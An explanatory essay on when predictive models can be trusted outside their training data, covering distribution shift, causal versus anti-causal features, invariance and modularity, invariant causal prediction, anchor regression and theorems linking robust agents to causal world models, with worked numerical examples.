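# When to trust a predictive model outside its training data: stable causes, stable context and a world that reacts

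## Why would a pattern found in past data hold in new use?

A predictive model uses known facts about a case, called inputs (X), to estimate a fact not yet known, called the outcome (Y). A bank's fraud model estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent from its amount, time and place. A hospital's model may use a patient's age, blood pressure and past admissions to estimate the probability that the patient will be readmitted within a month. Both models estimate P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome among cases with those inputs, using past cases with recorded outcomes.

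The past cases used to train a model come from a particular population and period, under particular measurement practices and policies. These conditions are the training context. Deployment is the use of the model on new cases, usually to inform a decision. Fitting a model closely to old cases does not make new cases resemble them, so anyone who deploys it needs another reason to expect the pattern to last.

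The usual check is a held-out test, in which a developer sets aside a random part of the data, trains the model on the rest, and counts its errors on the part set aside. The test catches a model that has only memorised its training cases, but it can do little more, because the held-out cases come from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good held-out score as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution. A good score on one hospital's data therefore gives no such assurance about a hospital in another city, or about the same hospital five years later.

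In a medical case they cite, a skin-cancer classifier relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged to be cancerous. Ink is an excellent predictor in the archive, and a model that uses it also scores well on held-out images because they contain ink too. But if a clinic runs the model before any doctor has judged the lesion, there is no ink for the model to use.

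Even when the data contain no such trap, models with equal held-out scores can behave differently in new use. D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the same data with the same design, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the random starting point of training. The models' held-out scores stayed about the same, but their results diverged on stress tests, which probe behaviour under conditions that matter in practice. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that, without further assumptions, picking the model with the best held-out score is not a reliable way to choose one for use elsewhere.

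### How a new setting can differ from the old one

A domain is one population, place or period from which a dataset comes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, define it as a set of pairs (x, y) with one joint distribution, and note that accuracy typically drops significantly when a model trained in one domain is used in another. A joint distribution factors into two parts, P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X), and either part can change between domains.

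Covariate shift is a change in P(X) alone, so the mix of inputs changes but the outcome rate for any given input stays the same. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the outcome rate for a given input. For example, a training set might be 80% group A, with an event rate of 10%, and 20% group B, with a rate of 40%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. A model learns the two group rates and is then used in one of two new settings.

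| Setting | Share of B | Rate in A | Rate in B | Overall rate | Model's estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training context | 20% | 10% | 40% | 16% | 40% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 10% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Concept shift | 20% | 10% | 20% | 12% | 40% |

If half the cases come from each group, the overall rate rises to 25%. A manager who budgeted for 16 events per hundred cases will run short, but the model's estimate for each group is still correct. If B's rate instead falls from 40% to 20%, the model's estimate for B is twice the true rate, and reweighting the groups won't correct it.

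Accuracy can mislead here. Suppose someone predicts "event" whenever the estimate exceeds 50%. Neither group's estimate is that high, so the prediction is always "no event", which is correct for 84% of the training cases. Accuracy drops to 75% under the covariate shift, though nothing is wrong with the model, and rises to 88% under the concept shift, though the model is now badly wrong about B.

The example makes covariate shift look a little less harmful than it can be, because two groups with plenty of cases in each are easy to learn. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, point out that a model fitted to limited data may favour a simple function that works where training cases were dense and fails where they were sparse. If new cases fall where training cases were sparse, the model has a poor estimate of P(Y | X) there, even though the true P(Y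 | X) has not changed. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the classifier may fail to recognise it.

The kind of shift to expect depends partly on how the inputs relate to the outcome. A causal feature is an input that influences the outcome, while an anti-causal feature is an effect of the outcome, as a symptom is of a disease. For a model of diabetes, Nastl and Hardt count education and former smoking as causal and high blood pressure as anti-causal, since diabetes raises the risk of it. They place obesity in between because it contributes to diabetes, and insulin therapy can cause weight gain.

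Anti-causal features are common and often predict very well, but they become unreliable when the outcome becomes more or less frequent. Let group B in the example be people with a cough, group A people without one, and the event an infection that causes coughing. Of every hundred people in training, 16 have the infection and half of them (8) cough, while 84 don't have it and one in seven of them (12) cough. The infection rate among coughers is therefore 40%. If infections double to 32 per hundred and both coughing rates stay the same, there will be 16 infected coughers and about 10 uninfected ones, which raises the infection rate among coughers to 62%. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) lists this pattern separately as prior probability shift, where P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) holds. For the model's user, the result is a concept shift because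 the 40% is now wrong, even though the disease produces coughs as before.

A confounder is a variable that influences both an input and the outcome, making them move together even if neither affects the other. An intervention is an outside action that sets a variable instead of leaving it to its usual causes. Schölkopf and colleagues use the example of the correlation between storks and human births. A model may predict the birth rate tolerably well from the number of storks, but a politician could not tell from the correlation whether an intervention, such as importing storks, would raise the birth rate.

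### Sampling from the target, or having a reason

In *Generalisability, prediction, and causation*, the statistician Thomas Lumley (2021) gave two good reasons to expect a learned pattern to hold for new cases. The best is that the training data are a probability sample of the cases on which the model will run, and the second-best is that the pattern results from causally stable relationships. In *Do predictive models need to be causal?* (January 2026), he argued that a model is useful only if its coefficients are about the same in use as in training. He wrote that "causality is all we've got" if random sampling does not guarantee this.

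In a probability sample, a chance procedure picks the cases, and every case in the target population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Lumley's example is a bank or tax authority that audits a random sample of its documents for error or fraud, fits a model to the audited ones, and applies it to the rest. Suppose 200 of the audited documents are of type B, and 80 of those contain errors. The estimated error rate for type B is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so the rate among all type B documents very probably lies between 33% and 47%. The random draw is enough to justify applying this estimate to the unaudited documents, even if nobody at the authority knows why type B documents go wrong more often.

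Extrapolation means using a model on cases that could not have entered the training sample. The same formula still gives a standard error, but it measures only the uncertainty about the old population. Even if ten million training cases from that population made the standard error tiny, the estimate for group B could still be 20 points too high, as in the last row of the table.

Lumley allows the audit model to run on the full collection only "in the short term". Next year's documents were not in the collection when the authority drew its sample, and people who learn what attracts an auditor may fill in their forms differently. Any model trained today and used next month extrapolates at least across time, because no one can randomly sample the future. Random sampling alone can therefore justify using a model only on cases that existed when the sample was drawn, such as the unaudited documents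 in an archive or the incomplete records of a population that somebody has already listed.

Lumley accepts that a pattern found by sampling still needs a reason behind it. If X and Y go together in a large random sample, chance is a poor explanation, so something must be producing the association. Sampling only means that the user doesn't have to find out what it is.

### Predictions that hold for causal reasons although no input is a cause

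A predictive pattern can rest on causes even if the input doesn't cause the outcome. In Lumley's example, a model uses hangovers this weekend to predict drinking next weekend. A hangover probably reduces drinking the next weekend, if it has any effect, since it puts some people off. Yet people with hangovers are more likely to drink next weekend, because drinking this weekend caused the hangover and people who drink one weekend tend to drink the next. A pill that prevented hangovers would change the input but leave next weekend's drinking roughly the same, so the model would underestimate drinking among people who took it.

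Credit scores also help predict car insurance claims, although a good score does not make anyone drive well. A recession or an illness can ruin a person's score without affecting their driving. But age, income, place of residence and general caution about risk influence both the score and the claims, and these confounders make the score useful to insurers. Insurers in the United States used to send Lumley offers based on his good credit score, though he had neither a car nor a licence. In 2021 he introduced the case as an example of prediction without causation, then withdrew it a paragraph later, arguing that insurers would have no use for the association if it had no causal explanation.

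The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had earlier made the general claim behind such cases. He proposed that when two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they share an earlier common cause, and that once we know whether this cause occurred, neither event gives further information about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and leading lady usually eat together, and on 10% of nights the restaurant's food is tainted. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights and both are ill on 7.3%. If the man is ill, the chance that the lady is ill too is 0.073 / 0.17, or about 43%, so a stage manager could sensibly warn her understudy as soon as he reports sick.

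Suppose the two actors quarrel and start eating at separate restaurants, each with the same 10% risk, independent of the other. Each actor is still ill on 17% of nights, but his illness no longer helps predict hers, so the manager's estimate that she is ill when he is should fall from 43% to 17%. A held-out test on a random tenth of the old nights would have confirmed the 43%, because the actors ate together on those nights too. To foresee the change, the manager has to know about the shared meals, which the record of sick nights doesn't include.

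This is a practical reason to think about causes even when prediction is the only aim. In a follow-up, *Are predictive models enough?* (2026), Lumley observes that people who build predictive models commonly see their job as predicting the Y they want from the Xs they happen to have. He considers drawing a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, one of the best ways to discover that the answer needs a variable nobody has collected, such as where the actors had dinner.

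Lumley's wording is a little too strong, because some dependable patterns have a reason that is not a cause in any ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2 kg brick that falls and breaks in two by a truly random process. If one piece weighs 1.2 kg, the other must weigh 0.8 kg, because mass is conserved. Neither weight causes the other, and no earlier event fixed how the brick would split, yet we can safely predict one weight from the other. Philosophers use such cases to test Reichenbach's principle. For prediction, they show only that "reasons" is a better word than "causes", and Lumley uses "reasons" in most of his argument. A model's user needs something that keeps producing the pattern, and in medicine, lending or insurance that will nearly always be a causal process.

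### Mushrooms, and patterns passed down by descent

Lumley's example of failure uses a well-known practice dataset for machine learning, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987). It has 8,124 rows, each with 22 features, such as odour, gill colour and habitat, and a label that marks the mushroom as edible or poisonous. The descriptions come from an Audubon Society field guide and cover 23 species from the genera *Agaricus* and *Lepiota*. Lumley reports that a standard method such as XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, predicts the label very well, but that the resulting model would classify some examples of *Amanita phalloides*, the death cap, as edible, an error that could kill someone. He gives no error rate.

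The good score is less impressive than it looks because of how the data is structured. Each row is a hypothetical specimen that the dataset's makers derived from a species description, with about 350 rows per species on average. A random split will almost always put specimens of the same species in both the training and test sets. The test therefore measures how well the model recognises species in its training data, which did not include the death cap. According to the field guide, no simple rule distinguishes edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

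Gill colour has no effect on toxicity, but Lumley explains that it predicts edibility within these genera because of common descent. Each genus goes back to a single ancestor, and each species within it to a more recent one. If the first ancestor to gain or lose a toxin happened to have gills of a certain colour, its descendants will tend to share both its gill colour and its toxicity or lack of it. He finds the same pattern among countries. Those with English as an official language are more likely to have parliamentary government because many of them took both from the same place.

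He offers this as one of the few exceptions to his rule that dependable patterns have causal reasons, but it is only a partial exception, because inheritance is a causal process that keeps copying both traits together. Bromham and Yaxley (2023) remark in *Neighbours and relatives* that all correlations are caused by something, though perhaps relatively few reveal a direct causal link between the things correlated. Here, gill colour and toxin production are linked only by their presence in the same lineage. The pattern is safe enough to use within that lineage. In another lineage the two traits may be paired differently or have no connection, and studying more *Agaricus* specimens, however many, provides no evidence about that.

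Patterns of this sort also look better supported than they are. Francis Galton argued over 130 years ago that, in comparisons between cultures, tribes that took a custom from one source are "duplicate copies of the same original" and should not count as separate confirmations. Geographic closeness has a similar effect. Bromham and Yaxley mention a significant correlation across countries between Nobel prizes and IKEA stores. Northern Europe has many of both, and the analysis treats each northern European country as independent evidence.

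They also describe a case in which such a pattern reverses from one domain to another. Worldwide, places with many languages tend to have many species, and threatened languages tend to be found where threatened species are. Within New Guinea, however, areas with more threatened languages tend to have fewer threatened mammals. Languages are most endangered in the lowlands, possibly because of colonisation or malaria, and mammals in the highlands, possibly because of hunting and population pressure or because more species live there. Once the analysis accounts for which places are neighbours, there is no significant association on the island. A model that had learned the global pattern and used mammals to estimate the danger to New Guinea's languages would have wrongly placed the greatest danger in the highlands.

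### Is a long record of success a third ground?

Many people who rely on a model would defend it by saying that it has worked for years, and could not point to a random sample or a causal process. Is that track record a separate reason to trust the model?

Two quantities can be correlated for centuries without sharing a cause. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Years with a high sea level have mostly been years with expensive bread, so someone who used one to predict the other would usually have been right. Yet there is no reason to think that the two share a cause, and each has kept rising for its own reasons. The predictions would go wrong as soon as either trend turned, and no one could have foreseen this from their centuries of success.

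In *A Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science Norton gives a general account of why records differ in value. He denies that there are universal rules for reasoning from observed cases to new ones, and holds that each such step is justified by some fact about the particular subject. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* explains his example of melting points. A few samples of bismuth establish the melting point of all bismuth, because bismuth is a chemical element and most elements are uniform in this respect. A few samples of wax establish very little about all wax, since "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two arguments have the same form and could have the same number of samples, but only the bismuth argument has a background fact that gives a reason to regard the samples as representative.

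One objection is that chemists learned about the uniformity of elements from earlier samples, so appealing to facts only moves the problem back a step. The objection is philosophically serious, though Norton believes his theory escapes it. It matters less to someone deciding whether to use a model, who can usually trace the justification back to facts that everyone in the dispute accepts.

On this view, a record of success is evidence for one of Lumley's two grounds rather than a third ground. It can show that the cases so far have been like the training cases, or that whatever produces the pattern has kept working. The strength of this evidence depends less on the length of the record than on what changed during it. A risk score that has held up through a recession, a new coding system and a move to three other hospitals has had more chances to fail than one used for thirty quiet years in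 a single hospital. A hundred correct warnings to the understudy, all from nights when the actors shared a table, are no evidence that a warning will be correct on the first night they don't.

A record can still be very good evidence that a pattern has some reason behind it, even if it doesn't reveal the reason, and people have often done well relying on such evidence. Lumley's example is the saying that a red sky at night is the shepherd's delight, which people can use without knowing why it works. In Britain, weather mostly comes from the west, so a red sunset is a sign that clear air is coming. In much of the tropics, the prevailing winds blow from the east, and a shepherd who had only the British record to go on would have no way of knowing not to use the rule there.

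## Why can a causal relationship survive a change that breaks a correlation?

The shepherd's rule fails in the tropics because it depends on the direction of the wind, which the rule leaves out. In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo explained in general why such rules break, using a car as an example. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can work out an accurate formula linking the position of the accelerator pedal to the car's top speed. The formula is all a driver needs to hold a given speed on that road, but it may stop working as soon as some part of the car wears out, and it doesn't explain how the car works. In Haavelmo's term, the formula lacks autonomy. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy because they describe some parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens in the others.

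The autonomy of a relationship is the range of changes elsewhere in the system that it would survive. A relationship with little autonomy can still predict well for a long time. For example, a formula that predicts a car's speed from the position of its gas pedal will keep working if nobody alters the car and the road stays dry. Haavelmo thought that finding autonomous relationships took knowledge of the subject, because you can't tell what would break an equation from how well it fits.

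### Invariance and interventions

The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of explanation on a similar idea. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), he calls a generalisation invariant if it would still hold under interventions on the variables it relates. He was rejecting the view that a generalisation must be either a law of nature without exceptions or a mere accident. Biology and economics have few exceptionless laws, yet their generalisations often explain things. Invariance describes these generalisations better because it comes in degrees, and a generalisation can be invariant within one domain and fail outside it.

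His example of a relationship that is not invariant is the correlation between a barometer's reading and storms. Suppose that changes in air pressure move the needle and also cause storms, and that the needle has no effect on the weather. The reading then predicts storms. To test whether it causes them, an experimenter could let a random number generator choose a high or low reading and nail the needle in place. The reading would then no longer predict storms.

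The nail works as a test because it satisfies Woodward's conditions for an intervention. It changes the reading, it could affect storms only through the reading, and the random choice makes it unrelated to air pressure, the other cause of storms. Giving patients a drug can fail these conditions. If patients know they are getting the drug, and the hope this gives them helps them recover, the experimenter has changed two causes of recovery at once.

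Causal relationships also differ in how easily a change of circumstances disrupts them. *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* borrows an extreme example from the philosopher David Lewis, a shot through the heart at close range, which would kill the victim whatever the weather or the victim's income. A medicine that works only on an empty stomach also causes recovery, but not if the patient has just eaten. Someone who wants to use a model in a new setting therefore needs to know both whether its relationships are causal and which changes they would survive.

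### What modularity assumes

Causal models usually represent a system as separate mechanisms, one for each variable. Each mechanism determines its variable's value from that variable's direct causes and random noise. Modularity is the assumption that an intervention on one variable replaces that variable's mechanism and leaves the others intact. The nail replaces the mechanism by which air pressure moves the needle, but air pressure still produces storms as before.

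If modularity holds, the distribution of an outcome Y, given all its direct causes, stays the same under any intervention on the other variables. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, trace this property to Haavelmo's concept of autonomy and build a statistical method on it. They require that the inputs include all the direct causes and that nobody intervene on Y itself.

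A cause can become a worse predictor of its effect if it acts indirectly and something changes an intermediate step. Suppose that rain makes a road wet and that cars skid on wet roads. If the council improves the drains, rain will predict skids less well than before because it will leave the road less wet. A car on a wet road will still be as likely to skid as ever.

Modularity is the assumption that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, but real interventions often disturb more than one. A hospital that buys a new scanner may also hire staff and start admitting different patients. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the change, so a model's user has to ask what else will happen at the same time.

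### An example with three variables

A small example shows what a causal model gains from modularity and what it gives up. Let X be a patient's exposure to a pollutant, Y the severity of a lung disease, and Z the score on a breathing test. All three have an average of zero, and X has a variance of 1. The mechanisms are

Y = X + u

Z = kY + v

where u and v are independent noise, each with a variance of 1. The number k is the strength of the test's response to the disease, and k = 1 in the training context. X is a causal feature and Z an anti-causal one. A hospital changes k if it replaces its testing machine, but Y = X + u still holds because the new machine doesn't affect anyone's lungs.

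A model that predicts Y from X alone uses X as its prediction. Its error is u, so its mean squared error is 1 whatever the value of k.

A model that uses both X and Z predicts Y better in training. X differs from Y by the noise u, and Z differs from Y by the noise v. The best prediction is the average, (X + Z)/2, which has an error of (u − v)/2. The variance of this error is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, half that of the causal model.

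Now let k change while the hospital keeps using the old formula. Substituting the two mechanisms gives

Y − (X + Z)/2 = [(1 − k)X + (2 − k)u − v]/2

and, since X, u and v are independent and each has a variance of 1, the mean squared error is

[(1 − k)² + (2 − k)² + 1]/4.

| k | Predict from X alone | Predict from (X + Z)/2 | Best prediction if k is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
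| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

At k = 0 the machine is broken and its scores are noise, but the old formula still bases half of its prediction on them. At k = −1 a new machine reports on a reversed scale, where a low score means severe disease, and the old formula's error is seven times what it was in training.

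The two models are equally accurate when (1 − k)² + (2 − k)² + 1 = 4, which simplifies to k² − 3k + 1 = 0. The solutions are k = (3 ± √5)/2, or about 0.38 and 2.62, and the causal model is more accurate only outside that range. The test could lose more than half its sensitivity, or become twice as sensitive, and the model that includes the symptom would still be more accurate. A modest rise in k even improves that model's accuracy, because the score then stands out more clearly from its noise.

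If the new value of k is known, the best prediction is (X + kZ)/(1 + k²). The right weight on Z, k/(1 + k²), depends on the mechanism that produces Z, so a user who predicts from X and Z faces a concept shift when the machine changes. Haavelmo used the word "confluent" for relations like this, which combine several mechanisms and break if any one of them changes. A speaker in a discussion recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* similarly suggested that a parameter, rather than the expected value of y for a given x, may carry over from the past to a new economic regime. Here the coefficient of 1 that links X to Y carries over, but the expected value of Y for given X and Z does not.

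### The worst case and the mild case

No matter what happens to k, the causal model's error stays at 1. This is an instance of a general result that Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, state for linear causal models. Take every set of coefficients b, find the largest mean squared error that any intervention on the inputs could produce with it, and choose the b for which this largest error is smallest. In symbols, with X now standing for all the inputs, the problem is

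minimise over b the maximum over F of E_F[(Y − Xᵀb)²]

where F ranges over the distributions that interventions on the inputs can produce. The solution is the vector of causal coefficients, which has a zero for every input that is not a direct cause of Y.

In the example, suppose a model predicts aX + bZ and someone sets Z to a fixed value c. The mean squared error becomes (1 − a)² + 1 + b²c². Unless b is zero, this error grows without limit as c grows, so only b = 0 keeps the error bounded. By the same reasoning, setting X to a large value rules out every a except 1. The only prediction left is X, which has a mean squared error of 1.

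The argument depends on interventions of unlimited size. It rules out a model that gives the breathing test a weight of 0.01 just as it rules out one with a weight of 0.5, because an extreme enough score would make either model's error disastrous. If real scores stay between −5 and 5, the guarantee protects against something that cannot happen, while doubling the hospital's error on every ordinary day. Rothenhäusler and colleagues likewise argue that real disturbances are seldom arbitrarily large and that exact invariance is too conservative for moderate ones.

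A worst-case comparison also doesn't account for how likely the bad case is. Suppose the machine keeps working as in training, except that with probability p the hospital gets the one with the reversed scale. The average error of (X + Z)/2 is 0.5(1 − p) + 3.5p = 0.5 + 3p, which is less than 1 as long as p is below one in six. If the only danger is a broken machine (k = 0), the average error is 0.5 + p, and the symptom is worth including unless a breakdown is more likely than not. Averages are the wrong guide when a single bad period would do irreparable harm, but for most uses of a predictive model, the size and probability of the expected change matter more than whether some change could ruin it.

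Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that causal features have a disappointing record on benchmarks partly because a small shift may not remove the advantage of a non-causal predictor. They add that some non-causal relationships are stable across all the settings a user cares about. In the example, if two cities differ only in the spread of pollution levels, (X + Z)/2 is the best prediction in both, with an error of 0.5 in each.

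### Searching for invariant relationships in data

The example assumes the mechanisms are known, but a researcher usually has a table of variables and doesn't know for certain which ones cause which. Peters and colleagues reason from stable predictions back to causes. If the direct causes of Y give the same prediction rule in every environment (roughly a domain, such as one hospital or one set of experimental conditions), a researcher with data from several environments can search for sets of inputs with that property. Their method is called invariant causal prediction.

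1. List every possible set of inputs, including the empty set.
2. For each set, fit Y to those inputs and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments. Discard the set if the test rejects this at a chosen level, such as 5%.
3. Report as causes only the inputs that appear in every remaining set.
4. For the size of each effect, combine the confidence intervals from all the remaining sets.

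The third step keeps only the inputs that belong to every set that passes the test, because several sets may pass and the researcher cannot tell which is the true set of direct causes. If the true set is among them, any input they all share must be a true cause. The method can therefore name a false cause only if the test wrongly rejects the true set, which happens with a probability of at most 5%. This proves the first part of the paper's main theorem. The second part concerns step 4. If the intervals for the true set have 95% coverage, the combined intervals contain the true effects with a probability of at least 90%.

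The method can easily return nothing. The table shows which of the four possible sets of inputs in the example pass for different pairs of hospitals, assuming no sampling error.

| What differs between the hospitals | No inputs | X | Z | X and Z | Causes reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the testing machine (k = 1 and k = 0) | passes | passes | fails | fails | none |
| Only the spread of exposure (variance of X is 1 and 2) | fails | passes | fails | passes | X |
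| Nothing | passes | passes | passes | passes | none |

If only the machine differs, severity has the same distribution in both hospitals, so even the empty set passes and the method reports no cause. If exposure varies more in one hospital, severity does too, and the empty set fails. X alone passes, and so do X and Z together because the machines are the same, so the method reports X, the only input in both sets. The method can therefore identify a cause only if the hospitals differ in a way that changes the distribution of severity, and adding more patients from identical hospitals would not help.

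Peters and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 kinds of artificial system and 1,000 datasets from each. Their method, invariant causal prediction, selected a false cause in no more than about 5% of datasets, as the theorem guarantees, while every rival method reached error rates of 40% or higher. But LiNGAM, which infers the direction of causation from the shape of the noise, was the best at finding exactly the right set of causes in 54 of the 100 systems, while invariant causal prediction was the best in 23.

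They then applied the method to yeast, using data on the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in the deletion strains than in normal yeast, so the empty set of causes fails the method's test. Among samples with the same activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer detectable, which makes YPL273W a plausible cause. Neither gene was among those deleted in this comparison. But many genes can affect both, and the researchers concede that real data of this kind probably violate their assumptions that relationships are linear and that there are no strong hidden causes.

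### Guarding against shifts of a chosen size

A user who expects moderate shifts may want a compromise between the most accurate model in training and the safest model in the worst case. Anchor regression offers a range of these compromises. It needs an anchor, a variable that comes from outside the system and accounts for some of the differences in the training data, such as the hospital where each test took place. The training data have to include the anchor, but new data don't.

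For any choice of coefficients, let r be a prediction error and r_A the part of it that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. If the anchor is the hospital, r_A is simply the average error at that hospital. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

E[(r − r_A)²] + γ E[r_A²].

The tuning parameter γ determines how heavily the method penalises errors that vary by hospital. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the result is ordinary least squares. A larger γ favours predictions that work about equally well at every hospital. As γ grows without limit, the result approaches an instrumental-variables estimate, which uses only the variation that the anchor produces. That estimate equals the causal coefficients if the anchor affects Y only through the inputs and is unrelated to hidden causes of Y.

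In the example, suppose that half the variance of v, the noise in the breathing test, comes from hospitals calibrating their machines differently, and that the training data are otherwise unchanged, with k = 1. The formula then gives Z a weight of 1/(1.5 + 0.5γ) and X the rest. The weight on Z is one half for γ = 1, as before, and a quarter for γ = 5. The table shows the mean squared errors if the model is used in hospitals whose calibration varies more than in training.

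| Prediction | Calibration variance as in training | 5 times as large | 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| (X + Z)/2, or γ = 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.88 |
| 0.75X + 0.25Z, or γ = 5 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.22 |
| X alone, or γ without limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A γ of 5 gives the best result when the variance is five times its training value, and it adds fairly little error if nothing changes. More generally, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove for linear systems that each γ above 1 minimises the largest error over all shifts up to a corresponding size, in the directions in which the anchor already moves the data. If the anchor also influences Y directly or through hidden causes of Y, it is impossible to recover the causal coefficients, but the protection against these shifts remains.

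Anchor regression's guarantee covers larger versions of differences that the training data contain, but not new kinds of difference. If every hospital in the training data had calibrated its machine in the same way, r_A would be zero for every model, and changing γ would make no difference. The reversed scale is a new kind of difference because it changes k instead of adding something to Z. The compromise still has a smaller error there, 1.88 instead of 3.5, but only because it relies less on the test. The user also cannot determine from the data which γ to choose, because that depends on how different the next hospital will be.

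### What must an agent know to adapt to many shifts?

So far the model has kept its formula while the world changed. The last column of the first table shows how much better someone could do by changing the formula to fit the new machine. With the reversed scale, the right formula is (X − Z)/2, which has an error of 0.5, well below the error of predicting from X alone. Finding this formula requires knowing what affects Z and how, so a causal model of the whole system is more useful than a list of causal features.

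Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a kind of converse: any agent that can adapt to a wide enough range of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that makes decisions to get a high score, so a predictive model counts, with its prediction as the decision and its accuracy as the score.

The shifts in the proof are local interventions and mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to any other variable, for instance by fixing it, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. In a mixture, chance decides which local intervention takes place. The agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. The theorem states that if the agent's decisions are optimal under every such mixture, an observer could reconstruct the complete causal graph, and all the probabilities in it,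 for every variable that influences the score.

The idea behind the proof is to look for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Imagine a doctor who has to guess whether an unexamined patient has an infection, and who scores a point for a correct guess. The best guess is "yes" if the probability exceeds 50%. Suppose we tell the doctor that a share q of the patients, chosen at random, have been given the infection, and that all the others have been vaccinated. If we raise q step by step and the doctor switches to "yes" at 37.5%, then the infection rate p that the doctor expects among vaccinated patients must satisfy

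0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5

so p = 20%. If we repeat the exercise with unvaccinated patients and the switch comes at a q of one sixth, p is 40%. The doctor has never mentioned a probability, yet the two switching points reveal a belief that the vaccine halves the risk. Richens and Everitt use many such mixtures to recover the links between all the relevant variables, including ones the agent cannot observe.

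The theorem depends on several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its score, which is true of many predictions but not of a robot moving objects around. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise the agent could ignore that state. The observer must know how the score is calculated. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced systems in which a variable's influence happens to have no effect on the average score.

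A second theorem covers imperfect agents. If the agent always scores within a small margin of the best possible, the observer recovers an approximate causal model, with errors that grow in proportion to the margin. That model may omit weak causal links. A third theorem shows the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions under these shifts.

A large dataset from one hospital shows how often each combination of disease severity and test score occurs, but those frequencies are compatible with the disease causing the score and with the score causing the disease. The right way to adapt to a shift depends on which is true. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to such shifts implicitly requires causal discovery, or working out what causes what, which no algorithm can do from those frequencies without further assumptions or data.

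A model that has coped with a few new hospitals need not contain a causal model. The theorem requires success under every mixture of interventions on every environmental variable, and no real model has faced more than a tiny fraction of these. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, though less complete. In the theorem, "learned" means only that an observer could extract the causal model from the agent's decisions. The theorem does not show that the agent stores this model in any recognisable form.

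Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove one of the restrictions in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, which proves a similar result for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot in a factory. *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about what an agent knows of its environment if it can pursue many different goals there. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of each action is an exception, because it can act optimally without learning how its actions change what comes next.

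### Where the protection ends

The guarantee for causal predictors requires all the direct causes of Y, and most datasets lack some of them. Suppose a hidden variable H, such as poverty, increases both exposure and severity:

X = H + w

Y = X + H + u

where H, w and u are independent and each has a variance of 1. A regression of Y on X gives a coefficient of 1.5, because X also stands in for the poverty that accompanies it. The mean squared error is 1.5. If a clean-air programme then breaks the link between poverty and exposure, while exposure varies as much as before, the error rises to 2.5. X was a direct cause of Y all along, and the prediction still broke.

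Missing causes are harmless if they are independent of the measured ones and have the same distribution in every setting, since they then behave like ordinary noise. Peters and colleagues extend their result to this case. This condition is hard to meet. Machlanski and colleagues note that researchers can rarely claim to have measured every cause, so hidden causes that vary between settings are likely to distort predictions.

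An intervention on Y itself also removes the protection, and it can reverse the ranking of the models. In the original example with k = 1, suppose a new strain of the disease makes every case 2 units more severe than exposure alone would suggest. The causal model misses all of this extra severity, and its mean squared error rises from 1 to 5. The breathing test registers it, so the error of (X + Z)/2 rises only from 0.5 to 1.5. An effect of Y carries information about what happened to Y, including changes that couldn't be predicted from its known causes. This gives a hospital that expects new strains good reason to keep the test in its model, although it should be wary of the test if it expects new machines.

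Peters and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for their method. If a researcher believes that interventions on Y occurred in at most a few environments, a set of inputs can count as invariant as long as it passes the test in all the others. This helps to find the causes of Y, but not to predict Y in a new environment where somebody has intervened on it.

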